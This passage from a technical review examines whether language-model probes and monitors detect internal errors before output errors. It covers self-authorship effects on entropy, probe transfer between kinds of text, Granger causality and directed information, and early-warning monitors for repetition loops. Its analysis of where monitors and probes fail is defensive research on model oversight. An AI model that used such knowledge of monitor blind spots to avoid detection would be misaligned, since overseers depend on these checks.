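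The size of the effect is less clear. According to the abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. But when G. and Lindsey compared models of different sizes, entropy on a model's own text was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower at about 70 billion parameters. At about 2 billion, there was almost no difference, and entropy was sometimes slightly higher on the model's own text, so the ratio in the abstract can't hold for the small models.

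The gap is much larger when genre and format change along with the writer. The chat version of Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own answers and 1.74 nats on web pages without chat formatting. Authorship can explain only part of that difference, but a researcher who compared a chat model's answers with a corpus would measure all of it.

Base models seem to lack the effect. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on all five sets of answers. This is weak evidence, because the answers came from the chat version rather than the base model. A better test used checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B from successive stages of training, each reading text it had written itself. The base model showed essentially no advantage. An advantage appeared after the model was trained to imitate example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences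 between answers extended it to text in the user's turn and text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning increased it further.

Most models in lead-lag studies of board games should therefore avoid this bias, because they are small and have had no post-training. The risk is greatest for large chat models, which are the ones people want to monitor.

Surprise probably explains part of the effect. A model's own text contains few high-surprise tokens, and low surprise lowers the entropy of the next prediction. In a conversation, the intercept $\beta$ in the equation above was also strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Outside chat formatting, the intercept was close to zero.

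To test whether Llama-3.1-70B uses an internal measure of surprise, G. and Lindsey grouped its hidden states by the surprisal of the latest token, averaged each group, and pushed the model's activations towards one average or another. The output entropy rose when they pushed towards high surprise and fell when they pushed towards low surprise. They could find the model's own entropy in its hidden states in the same way, but pushing along that direction had almost no effect. When the target entropy varied over 0.93 nats, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 nats on web text.

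#### Different directions for the same quantity

The hidden states also store these quantities in different directions depending on which model wrote the text, a more serious finding for probes. G. and Lindsey compared averages from the chat model's own answers with averages from conversations in which they had swapped in answers by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, keeping the model and chat format the same. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular directions, almost as far apart as those from the chat model on its own text and the base model on web pages.

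A linear probe measures how far a state lies along one fixed direction. If the model encodes the same quantity along a perpendicular direction in another kind of text, the probe will miss it. The probe's readings would then look like representation errors, even though the hidden states still contain the quantity.

This may not happen to a probe for the coin's location, for several reasons. The quantities were entropy and surprise, which, unlike the coin's location, are closely related to whose text the model is reading. The swapped-in answers came from a much smaller model, so they may have differed in quality as well as authorship. The results also disagree on how much of the structure, apart from its direction, stays the same. The main text gives values of 0.2 to 0.5 for one measure of similarity between the base model and the chat model on its own text, but the appendix gives at least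 0.79 for six of eight quantities.

G. and Lindsey note further limits. Some experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B's chat version, all the models were well behind the best available, and the prompts were simple. They didn't test agents, whose context mixes their own text with files and tool output. They also don't know how a model detects that a text is its own.

#### Conflicts with a plan

Reference text can conflict with something the model was about to write. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Across 50 attempts, the chat version often chose the same food, while the base model's choices varied more. G. and Lindsey then supplied the first words of an answer, such as "Haggis is", and let the model continue. According to their graphs, the chat model's entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher than when the question itself asked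 about haggis. (One sentence in the main text gives the opposite direction, but the heading and the rest of the discussion agree with the graphs.) In the base model, the supplied words lowered the entropy, presumably because they narrowed an open question.

In the coin game, a chat model might plan to move the coin to box 3 before the reference text moves it to box 1. The model's outputs could then stay more uncertain for many tokens while the model still encodes the coin's location correctly. A researcher would see surprisal rise where the text departed from the plan and stay high for many tokens.

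#### The prompt around the text

The way a researcher presents a text affects the probabilities of its tokens, even in base models. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then recomputed the probability of every token in the same poems under different prompts. A prompt that asked for a rating or an opinion changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as a reworded request for the poem. The pattern was similar in four other models, one of them also a base model.

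The model had written all of these poems itself, so the prompt caused this effect, not authorship. It could still affect a comparison between free-running and teacher-forced text. If the free-running prompt is "Continue this story" and the teacher-forced prompt is "Check this story", the probabilities will differ for that reason alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was largest at the start of the poem and shrank as the text grew, so it would also create a trend with position.

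#### Effects on thresholds

The entropy effect changes the size of probability errors even when the model prefers the right token every time. Suppose a model gives the correct number a probability of 0.98 in its own text and 0.90 in reference text, and the researcher counts any probability error above 0.05 as an output error. The researcher will then record an output error at every statement in the reference text and none in the model's own text. The threshold turns a small difference in confidence into a large difference in error rates, so it can change whether internal or output errors seem to come first.

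### States in the prompt and in the answer

Researchers can look for an effect of authorship by comparing a model's hidden states over a prompt with those over its answer. When Qwen3-14B described the scene given in a caption, its average hidden state over the answer scored 0.410 for how well it matched the images, compared with 0.184 over the prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. Wang, Isola and Cheung conclude that generation makes the caption's content easier to recover.

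The prompt and answer differed in more than authorship. The prompt contained a short caption, while the answer was up to 128 tokens long and could add facts that the model remembered about the scene. The answer's states also came later, after the model had processed the whole caption. The gap would probably remain if another writer had produced the same tokens, because, by the replay identity, the same tokens produce the same states. So a lead-lag analysis shouldn't pool prompt and answer positions, but the 0.410 isn't evidence that a model represents its own text better.

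Having each model read both sets of descriptions removes this difference, because each text is then read both by the model that wrote it and by one that didn't. When Qwen3 read its own answers, the match with the images rose and fell in a regular sequence as the model repeated the prompt, recalled facts and described the scene. This pattern disappeared when one model read the other's text, so the words alone don't determine it. But OLMo3 matched the images better on Qwen3's descriptions, so reading another model's text isn't always a disadvantage, at least when the other model has more knowledge.

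Even a phrase with no factual content can affect a model's internal states. Wang, Isola and Cheung turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it normally writes "Let me recall what I know", and began its answer with that phrase. The match between the model's states and the images rose sharply at the phrase, before the text had mentioned anything in the scene. A reference text without such phrases might therefore produce worse states than the model's own text, even if both contain the same facts.

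### Probes moved from one kind of text to the other

If hidden states differ between teacher-forced and free-running text, a probe trained on one may give wrong results on the other. Several studies have tested this with probes that detect false or unsupported statements.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated an earlier experiment that trained a probe on true and false statements built from tables, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They then applied the probe to 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7b had written. At the last layer, it classified 64% of them correctly, but its AUROC was 0.77, so it ranked the sentences better than that accuracy suggests. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.89 raised accuracy to 73%. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the threshold, because the probe's scores had shifted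 upwards on the model's own text.

The effect of changing the text depended on the layer. The last-layer probe was right 64% of the time both on table statements about topics it hadn't seen in training and on the model's own sentences. At layer 20, which worked best for the table statements, accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. Some of this drop may be due to harder facts in the model's sentences. Servedio and colleagues also trained and tested probes entirely on answers that models had written to trivia questions. They chose questions that the model got right about half the time, and the probes' average accuracy stayed below 60%.

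CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, compared the two kinds of training text more directly. For the first training set, Llama-2-13b wrote news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, and annotators marked what the source material didn't support. For the second, the researchers edited reference responses or their sources to create mismatches. The table gives each probe's F1 score on the model's own text. F1 combines the share of bad responses a probe detects with the share of the responses it flags that are bad.

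| Task | Probe trained on the model's own text | Probe trained on edited reference text | Random guessing at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For the restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on reference text did no better than guessing on the model's own text, although it scored 0.99 on reference text like its training data. A probe trained on the model's own summaries scored only 0.17 on summaries edited by people. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different annotation rules for the two kinds of summary may explain the drop. People who edit a text also introduce different errors from those a model makes. So the results show that a probe can fail when the text changes, but not that the change of author is the cause.

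Studies that change only the text's author find much smaller effects. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five chat models on that model's own text, then tested it on text written by the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. For one of the models, a probe trained on another model's text scored at most 0.02 lower. CH-Wang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference when smaller and larger Llama-2 models read the 13-billion-parameter model's responses.

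In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found that error detectors reading a model's hidden states generally did slightly better on that model's own answers to trivia questions than on other models' answers. But the detector reading the largest model's states was usually the best, whichever model wrote the answer. Detecting errors therefore seems to depend more on how capable the reading model is than on whether it wrote the answer.

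These results are more reassuring about how well probes rank cases than about their thresholds. AUROC doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount, so it would not have shown the shift from 0.5 to 0.89. *Grounding Probes* (2026), in which one model reads text by others, also found that its default threshold fitted worse on new datasets, even though the AUROC on question answering stayed between 0.84 and 0.94. Much of the foreign text in these comparisons came from other chat models. A human-written story or a game record may differ more from a model's own text than another chat model's answer does.

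None of these probes decodes a world state such as the coin's location, so their results don't show how often such a probe would fail. Even a modest change in the probe's accuracy would matter in a lead-lag analysis. Suppose a probe misreads 2% of positions in the model's own text, where the researcher trained it, and 8% in reference text. If the misreadings are independent, the chance of at least one in the ten positions before an output error is about 18% in the model's own text and 57% in reference text. Internal errors would seem to come first far more often under teacher forcing, even if the model had tracked the coin equally well in both. To rule this out, the researcher would need to measure the probe's accuracy separately on each kind of text, at positions where the model is unlikely to have made a mistake.

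## Why Granger tests and directed information do not settle the direction

We can't tell from a cross-correlation whether an error lasted or caused another one. Economists and neuroscientists usually deal with this by asking a narrower question: does the past of one series improve our predictions of another, once we account for the other's own past?

### Three measures of predictive direction

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is the oldest of the measures built on this question. Take two series $A$ and $B$, write $B_{<t}$ for everything in $B$ before position $t$, and let $R[B_t \mid \cdot]$ be the mean squared error of the best prediction of $B_t$ from whatever follows the bar. Then $A$ Granger-causes $B$ if

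$$F_{A\to B} = \frac{R[B_t \mid B_{<t}]}{R[B_t \mid B_{<t},\, A_{<t}]}$$

is greater than 1. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, also give a more general definition, in which $A$ fails to Granger-cause $B$ if $B_t$ is independent of $A_{<t}$ given $B_{<t}$ and any other series the researcher has recorded. The answer is therefore relative to the set of recorded series, a point that Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, discuss too. Recording a third series can make a Granger cause disappear.

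Transfer entropy replaces prediction error with information. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), proposed it as a way to separate exchanged information from information that two systems share because of a common history:

$$T_{A\to B} = I(A_{t-k},\dots,A_{t-1};\; B_t \mid B_{t-l},\dots,B_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information, the information that the last $k$ values of $A$ add about $B_t$ once we know the last $l$ values of $B$. For jointly Gaussian series with unlimited histories, it equals half the logarithm of the Granger ratio.

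Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, adds up similar terms over a whole sequence of length $n$:

$$I(A^n \to B^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\; B_t \mid B_1,\dots,B_{t-1})$$

In directed information, the history grows with $t$ instead of covering a fixed window. Unlike transfer entropy, the sum also includes $A_t$, the value in the same row as $B_t$.

### Results on the linear model

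These measures do improve on the cross-correlation in the linear model. With the earlier numbers, the best prediction of the next state error from past state errors has a mean squared error of 1.16. Adding past output errors lowers it to 1.00, so the Granger ratio is 1.16. Without feedback, the ratio is exactly 1, even though the cross-correlation is far from zero in both directions.

But the result depends on which row holds the output error. The table splits the information the two series share, in nats per token, when feedback is present.

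| | Output error stored with the state that produced it | Output error stored at the token's position |
|---|---|---|
| Past states about the present output | 0.035 | 0.147 |
| Past outputs about the present state | 0.074 | 0 |
| State and output in the same row | 0.112 | 0.074 |

The total is 0.221 in both columns, but transfer entropy excludes the last row. A researcher using transfer entropy would conclude from the first column that the output mostly leads, and from the second that there is no feedback. Directed information includes the last row in whichever direction the researcher calls forward.

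Noise in the probe causes a different mistake, by making feedback appear where there is none. Suppose there is no feedback, but the probe adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each reading. Past output errors now improve the prediction of the next reading by about 1%, because each output error is a second, independent clue to the true state. With enough tokens, a significance test would count this improvement as feedback. The cross-correlation is more robust here, since the noise doesn't move its peak.

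A Granger test also cannot distinguish feedback from surprisal in reference text. Their equations have the same form, so with matching coefficients they give the same ratio of 1.16.

### The conservation law

When two series affect each other, their total dependence splits exactly into a forward part and a backward part. The primary source is Massey and Massey (2005), *Conservation of mutual and directed information*, and the law is

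$$I(A^n;\, B^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\; B_t \mid B_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(B_{<t};\; A_t \mid A_{<t})$$

The left side is the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences, which has no direction. The first sum is the directed information from $A$ to $B$. The second sum is the directed information from the past of $B$ to $A$, which is zero if $B$ never feeds back into $A$.

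The two parts measure prediction rather than influence, so a lead-lag study cannot use them to establish which series influences the other. Tsur and colleagues give an example in which $A$ is a series of fair coin flips and each $B_t$ equals the next flip, $A_{t+1}$. The law assigns all $n-1$ bits to the direction from $B$ to $A$, because $B$ reveals each flip before it happens. The split would be the same whether $B$ caused the flips or was copied from a list of them written beforehand. When a probe anticipates the next token, it is likewise unclear whether the internal state it reads influences that token or only predicts it.

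The notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) objects that measures of this kind seem to ignore confounding, but softens the objection in light of work that connects directed information to causal graphs. Schreiber had earlier found that transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than in reverse in recordings from a sleeping patient with apnea, but he noted that both could be responding to some outside trigger. In a language model, a confusing stretch of text could likewise trigger both the state error and the output error.

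### Zero in one direction, everything in the other

Because a transformer's hidden states are functions of the prefix, they can't tell us anything more about the next token once we know every token so far:

$$I(h_1,\dots,h_{t-1};\; x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = 0$$

This holds at every position and layer, and for every probe. It also holds for the representation error, since the prefix determines both the probe's reading and the coin's true location. When the history is the full text, no internal error can Granger-cause an output error.

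The conservation law then puts all the shared information in the other direction, from the tokens to the states. Taken literally, this would mean that the states have no effect on the text, although in free-running generation they produce the probabilities for every token. Under teacher forcing, where output errors can't affect the states at all, the shared information is also all in one direction, so the split can't distinguish the two regimes.

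Granger tests and directed information do not settle the direction because they track where new randomness enters, and in a transformer it enters only at the tokens, through the sampler or the writer's choices. The measures worked better in the linear model because its state had its own noise, $u_t$. A real transformer's state has no such noise, apart from rounding. The apparent noise in a series of state errors comes from text that the two error series leave out, and that text may well affect the output too.

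There is a second zero. *Lapras* (2026) writes the model's next-token distribution as

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_t / \tau)$$

where $h_t$ is the final-layer state, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns it into a score for each token, and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. In free-running text, the next token therefore depends on the earlier ones only through $h_t$. Given that state, the token history adds nothing, unless the sampler itself looks back at the text, as one with a repetition penalty does. In reference text the writer chose the next token, so this zero is guaranteed only if the state still identifies the whole prefix.

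A researcher can therefore show that either the state or the text is redundant by conditioning on the other.

#### A worked example

Any other value comes from cutting the history short or reading only part of the state. For example, a coin game with two boxes might open with "A careful narrator writes: The coin goes to box 1. The coin is in box". The narrator is "careful" in half the texts and "careless" in the other half, and the coin independently goes to box 1 or box 2 with equal probability. The model writes the right number with probability 0.9 for a careful narrator and 0.6 for a careless one. A probe decodes one bit, the coin's box, and is always right.

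Suppose the researcher's window holds only the last two tokens, "in box". These are the same in every text, so both numbers are equally likely and the uncertainty about the next token is 1 bit. The model's number agrees with the probed bit 75% of the time, so knowing that bit reduces the uncertainty to 0.81 bits. The transfer entropy from the probe to the next token is the difference, 0.19 bits.

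| Already known | Added | Information about the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Last two tokens | Probed bit | 0.19 bits |
| Last seven tokens | Probed bit | 0 |
| Whole text | Probed bit | 0 |
| Probed bit | Whole text | 0.09 bits |
| Whole final-layer state | Whole text | 0 |

The seventh token from the end is the number in "goes to box 1", so a window that includes it makes the probed bit redundant. The fourth row shows the effect of reading only part of the state. The probe gives the coin's location but not the narrator's reliability, which the text supplies.

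The model's behavior is the same in all five rows. The 0.19 bits would also be the same if the model never used the probed feature and instead copied the number from the previous sentence. So transfer entropy, whether positive or zero, isn't evidence of whether the decoded box influences the output.

The standard advice on choosing a history window makes the problem worse. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) notes that the result depends on the history length, and that we should generally let the receiving series' history grow without limit before interpreting the result as a transfer. For a token series, the history can grow only to the full prefix, and the transfer from the state is then zero.

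A longer window also doesn't guarantee that the measure identifies the right source. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy attributes to one source influences that can't be localized there. Suppose a coin is equally likely to start in either of two boxes, and an instruction, also chosen with equal probability, makes it stay or switch. The instruction alone gives no information about where the coin ends up, but it determines the location once the starting box is known. Transfer entropy conditions on the starting box and so attributes the whole bit to the instruction, although the two determine the location jointly.

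### Deterministic systems

*Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) warns that Granger's test can miss real influences in coupled deterministic systems. The test assumes that leaving out a cause's series removes its information. In these systems, the affected series often carries that information in its own past, so adding the cause doesn't improve the prediction.

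In the simplest case, a state error shrinks by 40% at each step and is the only cause of the output error, with $s_{t+1} = 0.6\,s_t$ and $y_t = 0.5\,s_t$. Then $y_{t+1} = 0.6\,y_t$, so the output error's own past predicts it perfectly and the state error adds nothing to the prediction.

One of Schreiber's simulations shows the same effect. He studied a lattice of 100 sites in which each site influenced only the next one along. Transfer entropy was larger in the true direction and consistent with zero in the other, a difference that lagged mutual information showed less clearly. But at a coupling strength of about 0.18, the lattice settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbors was then 1 bit, while transfer entropy was zero in both directions. Schreiber considers this the desired result, since the sites were no longer producing or exchanging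 information. But the equations still coupled the sites, so disturbing one could have affected the next.

Greedy decoding puts a language model in much the same position, because the prompt determines the whole text. Given the prompt, both terms of the conservation law are therefore zero. If the model falls into a repetitive loop, even a short window may be enough to predict the next token, and a probe will then seem to have no influence at a time when the output has clearly failed.

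Deterministic links can also make transfer entropy too large to interpret. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, when two variables exactly determine a continuous third, the transfer entropy is either zero or infinite. The finite values people report depend on how they bin the variable.

The transfer entropy from a token to the next hidden state is finite, because after a given prefix that state can take only as many values as the vocabulary has tokens. For a vocabulary of 128,000, it is at most 17 bits. But a researcher who treats the states as continuous vectors still has to choose bins or a similar resolution, and the estimate will depend on that choice. Schreiber recommends either fixing the resolution for the whole study or reporting how the result changes with it.

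### Why a feedback loop needs an outside input

Control engineers have long had to estimate how one part of a machine works while a controller reacts to it. In *Closed-loop identification revisited*, Forssell and Ljung (1999) review the methods for doing this and explain that several that work on an isolated system fail inside a loop because feedback makes the system's input depend on its past disturbances.

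A thermostat, for example, runs the heater hard on a cold night and hardly at all on a mild one, so the room stays at 20 degrees on both. A regression of room temperature on heating over those nights would find that the heater has no effect.

In the linear model, we can see exactly which information is missing. If the output has no noise of its own, then $y_t = c\,s_t$ and

$$s_{t+1} = (a + bc)\,s_t + u_t$$

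With $c = 0.5$, the data determine only the sum $a + bc = 0.8$. An error that carries over at $a = 0.6$ with feedback $b = 0.4$ fits as well as one that carries over at $a = 0.8$ with no feedback. More text from the same loop won't distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same text.

Now add a disturbance $d_t$ to the output that someone outside the loop chooses at random, so that $y_t = c\,s_t + d_t$. Since $d_t$ has nothing to do with the present state or with $u_t$, it can be related to the next state only through the feedback:

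$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d_t,\, s_{t+1})}{\mathrm{Var}(d_t)} = b$$

This works even if a confusing passage causes both state errors and output errors, because the passage doesn't influence $d_t$. Random noise in the probe makes the estimate less precise but, unlike in the Granger test, doesn't bias it. For the thermostat, the researcher could switch on a second heater at random times and measure how much the room warms up. In a language model, the researcher can substitute a token.

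An outside disturbance to the token can identify the token's effect on later states, but not whether the model used the feature decoded by a probe when choosing that token. Testing that requires disturbing the hidden state itself.

### Directed information in language-model research

Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, builds a theory of language models around directed information. The theory treats a model as a communication channel with a memory and a feedback loop. Its central quantity is the directed information from a prompt $S$ to the sequence $U$ of $m$ items that the model generates after it:

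$$I(S \to U) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} I(S;\; U_j \mid U_1,\dots,U_{j-1})$$

Each term is the information the prompt provides about one generated item beyond what the earlier generated items provide. Bai proposes using this quantity to analyze training and generation, for instance to find the least information that must pass from prompt to answer for the model to stay close to human text.

The prompt is complete before generation begins, so nothing the model writes can change it, and influence can run only from the prompt to the output. By the chain rule for information, the sum in the definition equals the ordinary mutual information between the prompt and the generated sequence. It does not show whether a model's states go wrong before its outputs. Bai also calls each $U_j$ an internal state in one place and compares it with a token's embedding in another. A lead-lag study needs two separate series,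 one for what the model encodes and one for what it writes.

A prompt Granger-causes the generated text if it changes the model's predictions at all. Bai places this relation on the lowest of the three levels in Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning, association. The second level covers what would happen if someone intervened, and the third covers what would have happened otherwise. Answering a question on one level with data from a lower level requires further assumptions. Whether an internal error caused an output error is a question for the upper levels, so this limit supports the case against settling it with a Granger test.

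Bai also argues that language models can't rise above the first level on their own. This much stronger claim doesn't follow from the limits of the test. For example, a thermostat intervenes on the room even though a Granger test can't reveal its mechanism.

Bai also suggests using the model's context window, typically between 8,192 and about a million tokens, as the history length for transfer entropy. This makes sense for measuring how much a prompt influences an answer. But if the history contains everything the model has read, the transfer entropy from a probe to the next token must be zero.

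### Predictability within a stated window

The zero for the full history assumes a reader who can compute anything from the text, including every hidden state of the model. Real monitors are much more limited. A small classifier that sees only the last 50 tokens may be unable to work out where the coin is, so a probe could add information. For such a monitor, the window is a real limit, and a positive transfer entropy measures how much the probe would help.

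The 0.19 bits in the worked example are useful in this sense, because they measure how much a probe for the coin's box improves predictions of the next number for someone who can see only two tokens. The figure fairly describes what the monitor gains if it is reported with the window, the probe, the row convention and the source of the text. It would be wrong to report it as showing that the hidden state drives the output.

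A monitor usually has access to the model's output probabilities as well, and these change what a probe can add. In free-running text, $p_t$ already contains everything that the prefix can tell us about the next token if the sampler uses nothing else. No probe can improve on it at lag 1. At longer lags a probe may still help. After "The coin goes", the distribution for the next word says little about the coin's location, but a probe may already decode the wrong box several tokens before the model has to write a number. A suitable measure of that advantage is

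$$I(b_t;\; y_{t+k} \mid p_t,\, x_{t-l+1},\dots,x_t), \qquad k \ge 2$$

where $b_t$ is the probe's reading and $y_{t+k}$ is the sampled error in the token at position $t+k$. If it is positive, the probe provides an early warning that the current output probabilities and the last $l$ tokens don't. The warning can be useful even if the decoded error has no effect on the later one, as a barometer is useful for predicting rain.

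## Published claims of early internal errors, sorted by source of text

Researchers in several studies report detecting errors early from a model's hidden states, but they mean different things by "early". Some read the states before the model starts its answer, and some read them while it writes. Others insert the error into the text themselves and read the states afterwards.

Whether a probe responds early depends on the onset of the failure, the position $\tau$ of its first token. A monitor gives each position a score $s_t$ and raises its first alarm at

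$$\alpha = \min\{t : s_t \ge \theta\}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold fixed in advance. If $\alpha < \tau$, the monitor has given an early warning. If $\alpha \ge \tau$, it has detected a failure that is already in the text. Both kinds of monitor can have an AUROC close to 1, because researchers usually compute it from one score per response, wherever in the response that score came from.

### States read before the answer begins

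The simplest way to exclude feedback is to read the state at the last token of the prompt. The model hasn't sampled anything at that point, so no output error can have affected the state. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024) is an early example. It reports that, in small models trained on synthetic mathematics problems, probes could detect some mistakes before the model wrote the first step of a solution.

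In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming tasks. The model wrote one program per task, and 40% passed their unit tests. A linear probe on the model's hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which programs would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks.

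Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco checked how much of the probe's performance came from prompt length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and three nonlinear models using only length did no better. Di Cicco then removed the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and retrained the probe. Its AUROC fell only to 0.842, so the probe decodes much more than length.

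The probe may still decode only how hard the task is. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study did not control for difficulty. It also stopped the model after 1,024 tokens, so the model was bound to fail any task that needed a longer program. A probe that identified such tasks would predict failure well without detecting anything wrong in the model's state.

A probe that reads the state at the last prompt token also can't distinguish between runs of the same task. That state depends only on the prompt, so if the model samples ten programs for one task, all ten start from the same state. The probe can therefore predict at most each task's chance of failure. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a 90% chance of failure, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. A probe that only separates hard tasks from easy ones ranks a failed run above a successful one in 81% of pairs and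 ties them in 18%. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.90, slightly higher than Di Cicco's.

Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task would help. Di Cicco tried something close to this by letting the model repair its failed programs and checking whether its internal state shifted differently when a repair worked. But of the 266 tasks the model failed at first, it solved only 20 within five attempts, too few to tell.

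The larger problem for a lead-lag analysis is that each answer has only one state reading and one verdict. The reading always comes before the answer, so the design can't show an output error coming first. The apparent lead is just the distance from the prompt to the error. If the model represented the task correctly at first and its state went wrong at token 200, just before a faulty line of code, the study would have no reading from that part of the text.

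Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, had three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about short passages, then replayed each answer through the model that wrote it. Singh calls this a teacher-forced pass, but the text is the model's own. Singh trained probes on questions in Hindi or English and tested them on questions that mixed the two languages, using the model's internal state at the last prompt token and again at the last answer token. AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 at the last prompt token. It was higher at the last answer token in all six comparisons, but only by 0.01 to 0.06.

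Most of what these probes decoded was therefore available before the first word of the answer, which suggests that it concerned the question more than any particular error. The small gain during the answer could have arisen at any token, including after the error. Some of the numbers are also imprecise. For example, the model Mistral gave acceptable answers to at most 22 of the mixed-language questions, fewer than 1%.

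### States read along the model's own text

#### The token before a wrong digit

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reads the model's state much closer to the error. The study gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471=" and read its state at the equals sign. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token was the first digit of the answer. The study counted the output as wrong if that digit was wrong. This test catches most of the model's errors on these sums.

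Half of the 800 sums in the data had wrong answers. Most of the error detectors were right more than 90% of the time, and some reached almost 95%. As with Di Cicco's programs, the model had not yet written any of its answer, so its own output could not have affected the result.

In a second experiment, the model solved word problems in several steps and wrote each step as an equation. The detectors were right for 80% to 90% of steps. The prefix included the model's own earlier steps, so a wrong state could result from an earlier wrong token. The test set had only about 137 steps, which makes each percentage uncertain by around six points.

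These states come one token before the error under the position convention, but at the same position if the error is stored with the state that produced it. The wrong digit is computed from this state, so the state must differ in some way between right and wrong answers, unless random sampling caused the error. The detectors performed close to chance in the early layers and well in the late ones. The study therefore shows an order within the computation of a single token. It did not include readings at earlier tokens, which might have shown a longer lead.

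A lead this short can still be useful. When the researchers used their probes to flag doubtful steps and had the model redo them, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct step wrong.

#### Warnings before a repetition loop

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) come closest to a proper test of timing in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They studied responses in which a model repeats itself in a loop until it reaches its token limit. Their evaluation method, PREWARN, separately scores alarms raised before and after the loop begins.

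They sampled ten responses per prompt from each of the chat versions of Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 3,630 prompts on mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. They set the temperature to 0.7 and limited responses to 4,096 tokens. On the 365 prompts in the main test set, 3% to 9% of each model's responses ended in a loop (116 from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral).

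Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached the limit and quoted the text where the loop began. Human reviewers then checked all of its labels in the test sets. The onset is the first token of the pattern's first occurrence.

De Negri and colleagues compared two kinds of probe. A frozen probe is a linear classifier on the model's own state at one layer. An adapted probe also trains small additions to the layers below it, so it needs a second pass through those layers. The training target for both was

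$$y_t = 1 \text{ if } t \ge \tau - 256, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

so the probes learned to respond up to 256 tokens before the onset.

The comparison also included six simple rules with no trained weights. One used only length and raised an alarm on the last token of any response that reached the limit. Three measured repetition in the text, and two measured how confidently the model predicted the next tokens. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise any alarm.

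The table gives some of the results. The warning window is the 256 tokens before the onset.

| Model and monitor | AUROC | Tokens flagged before the window | Tokens flagged in the window | Tokens flagged after onset | First alarm before onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Apertus, repetition rule | 0.998 | 15% | 23% | 91% | 27% | 230 after |
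| Apertus, entropy rule | 0.997 | 5% | 2% | 79% | 11% | 536 after |
| Apertus, frozen probe | 0.999 | 6% | 19% | 87% | 66% | 172 before |
| Apertus, adapted probe | 0.999 | 35% | 52% | 97% | 70% | 214 before |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.999 | 3% | 9% | 64% | 59% | 137 before |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.992 | 5% | 3% | 57% | 26% | 108 after |
| Mistral, best adapted probe | 0.995 | 21% | 22% | 81% | 39% | 44 after |

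The AUROCs are almost the same, although the length rule can never give a warning. The AUROC uses only the highest score in each response, which usually comes from a token deep inside the loop. When De Negri and colleagues kept only that token's score, almost every early warning disappeared and the AUROC did not change.

AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing among probes. The researchers trained 27 versions of the probe for Apertus and ranked them by AUROC and by tokens flagged in the warning window, on both validation and test data. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the validation ranking by flagged tokens agreed with the test ranking by flagged tokens at 0.94, while the AUROC ranking agreed with it at only 0.33. The share of the window flagged differed by a factor of seven between the best and worst layers, although AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer.

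The evidence of early warning is good for Apertus and Llama. The frozen probes' alarms came before the onset of the loop in 66% of cases for Apertus and 59% for Llama, compared with 25% and 34% expected from alarms placed at random. The probes also flagged about three times as many tokens in the warning window as earlier in the same responses. Training on the 256 tokens before the onset doesn't fully explain the early alarms, because a probe trained only to recognize text from the onset onwards still raised its first alarm early in 55% of Apertus loops.

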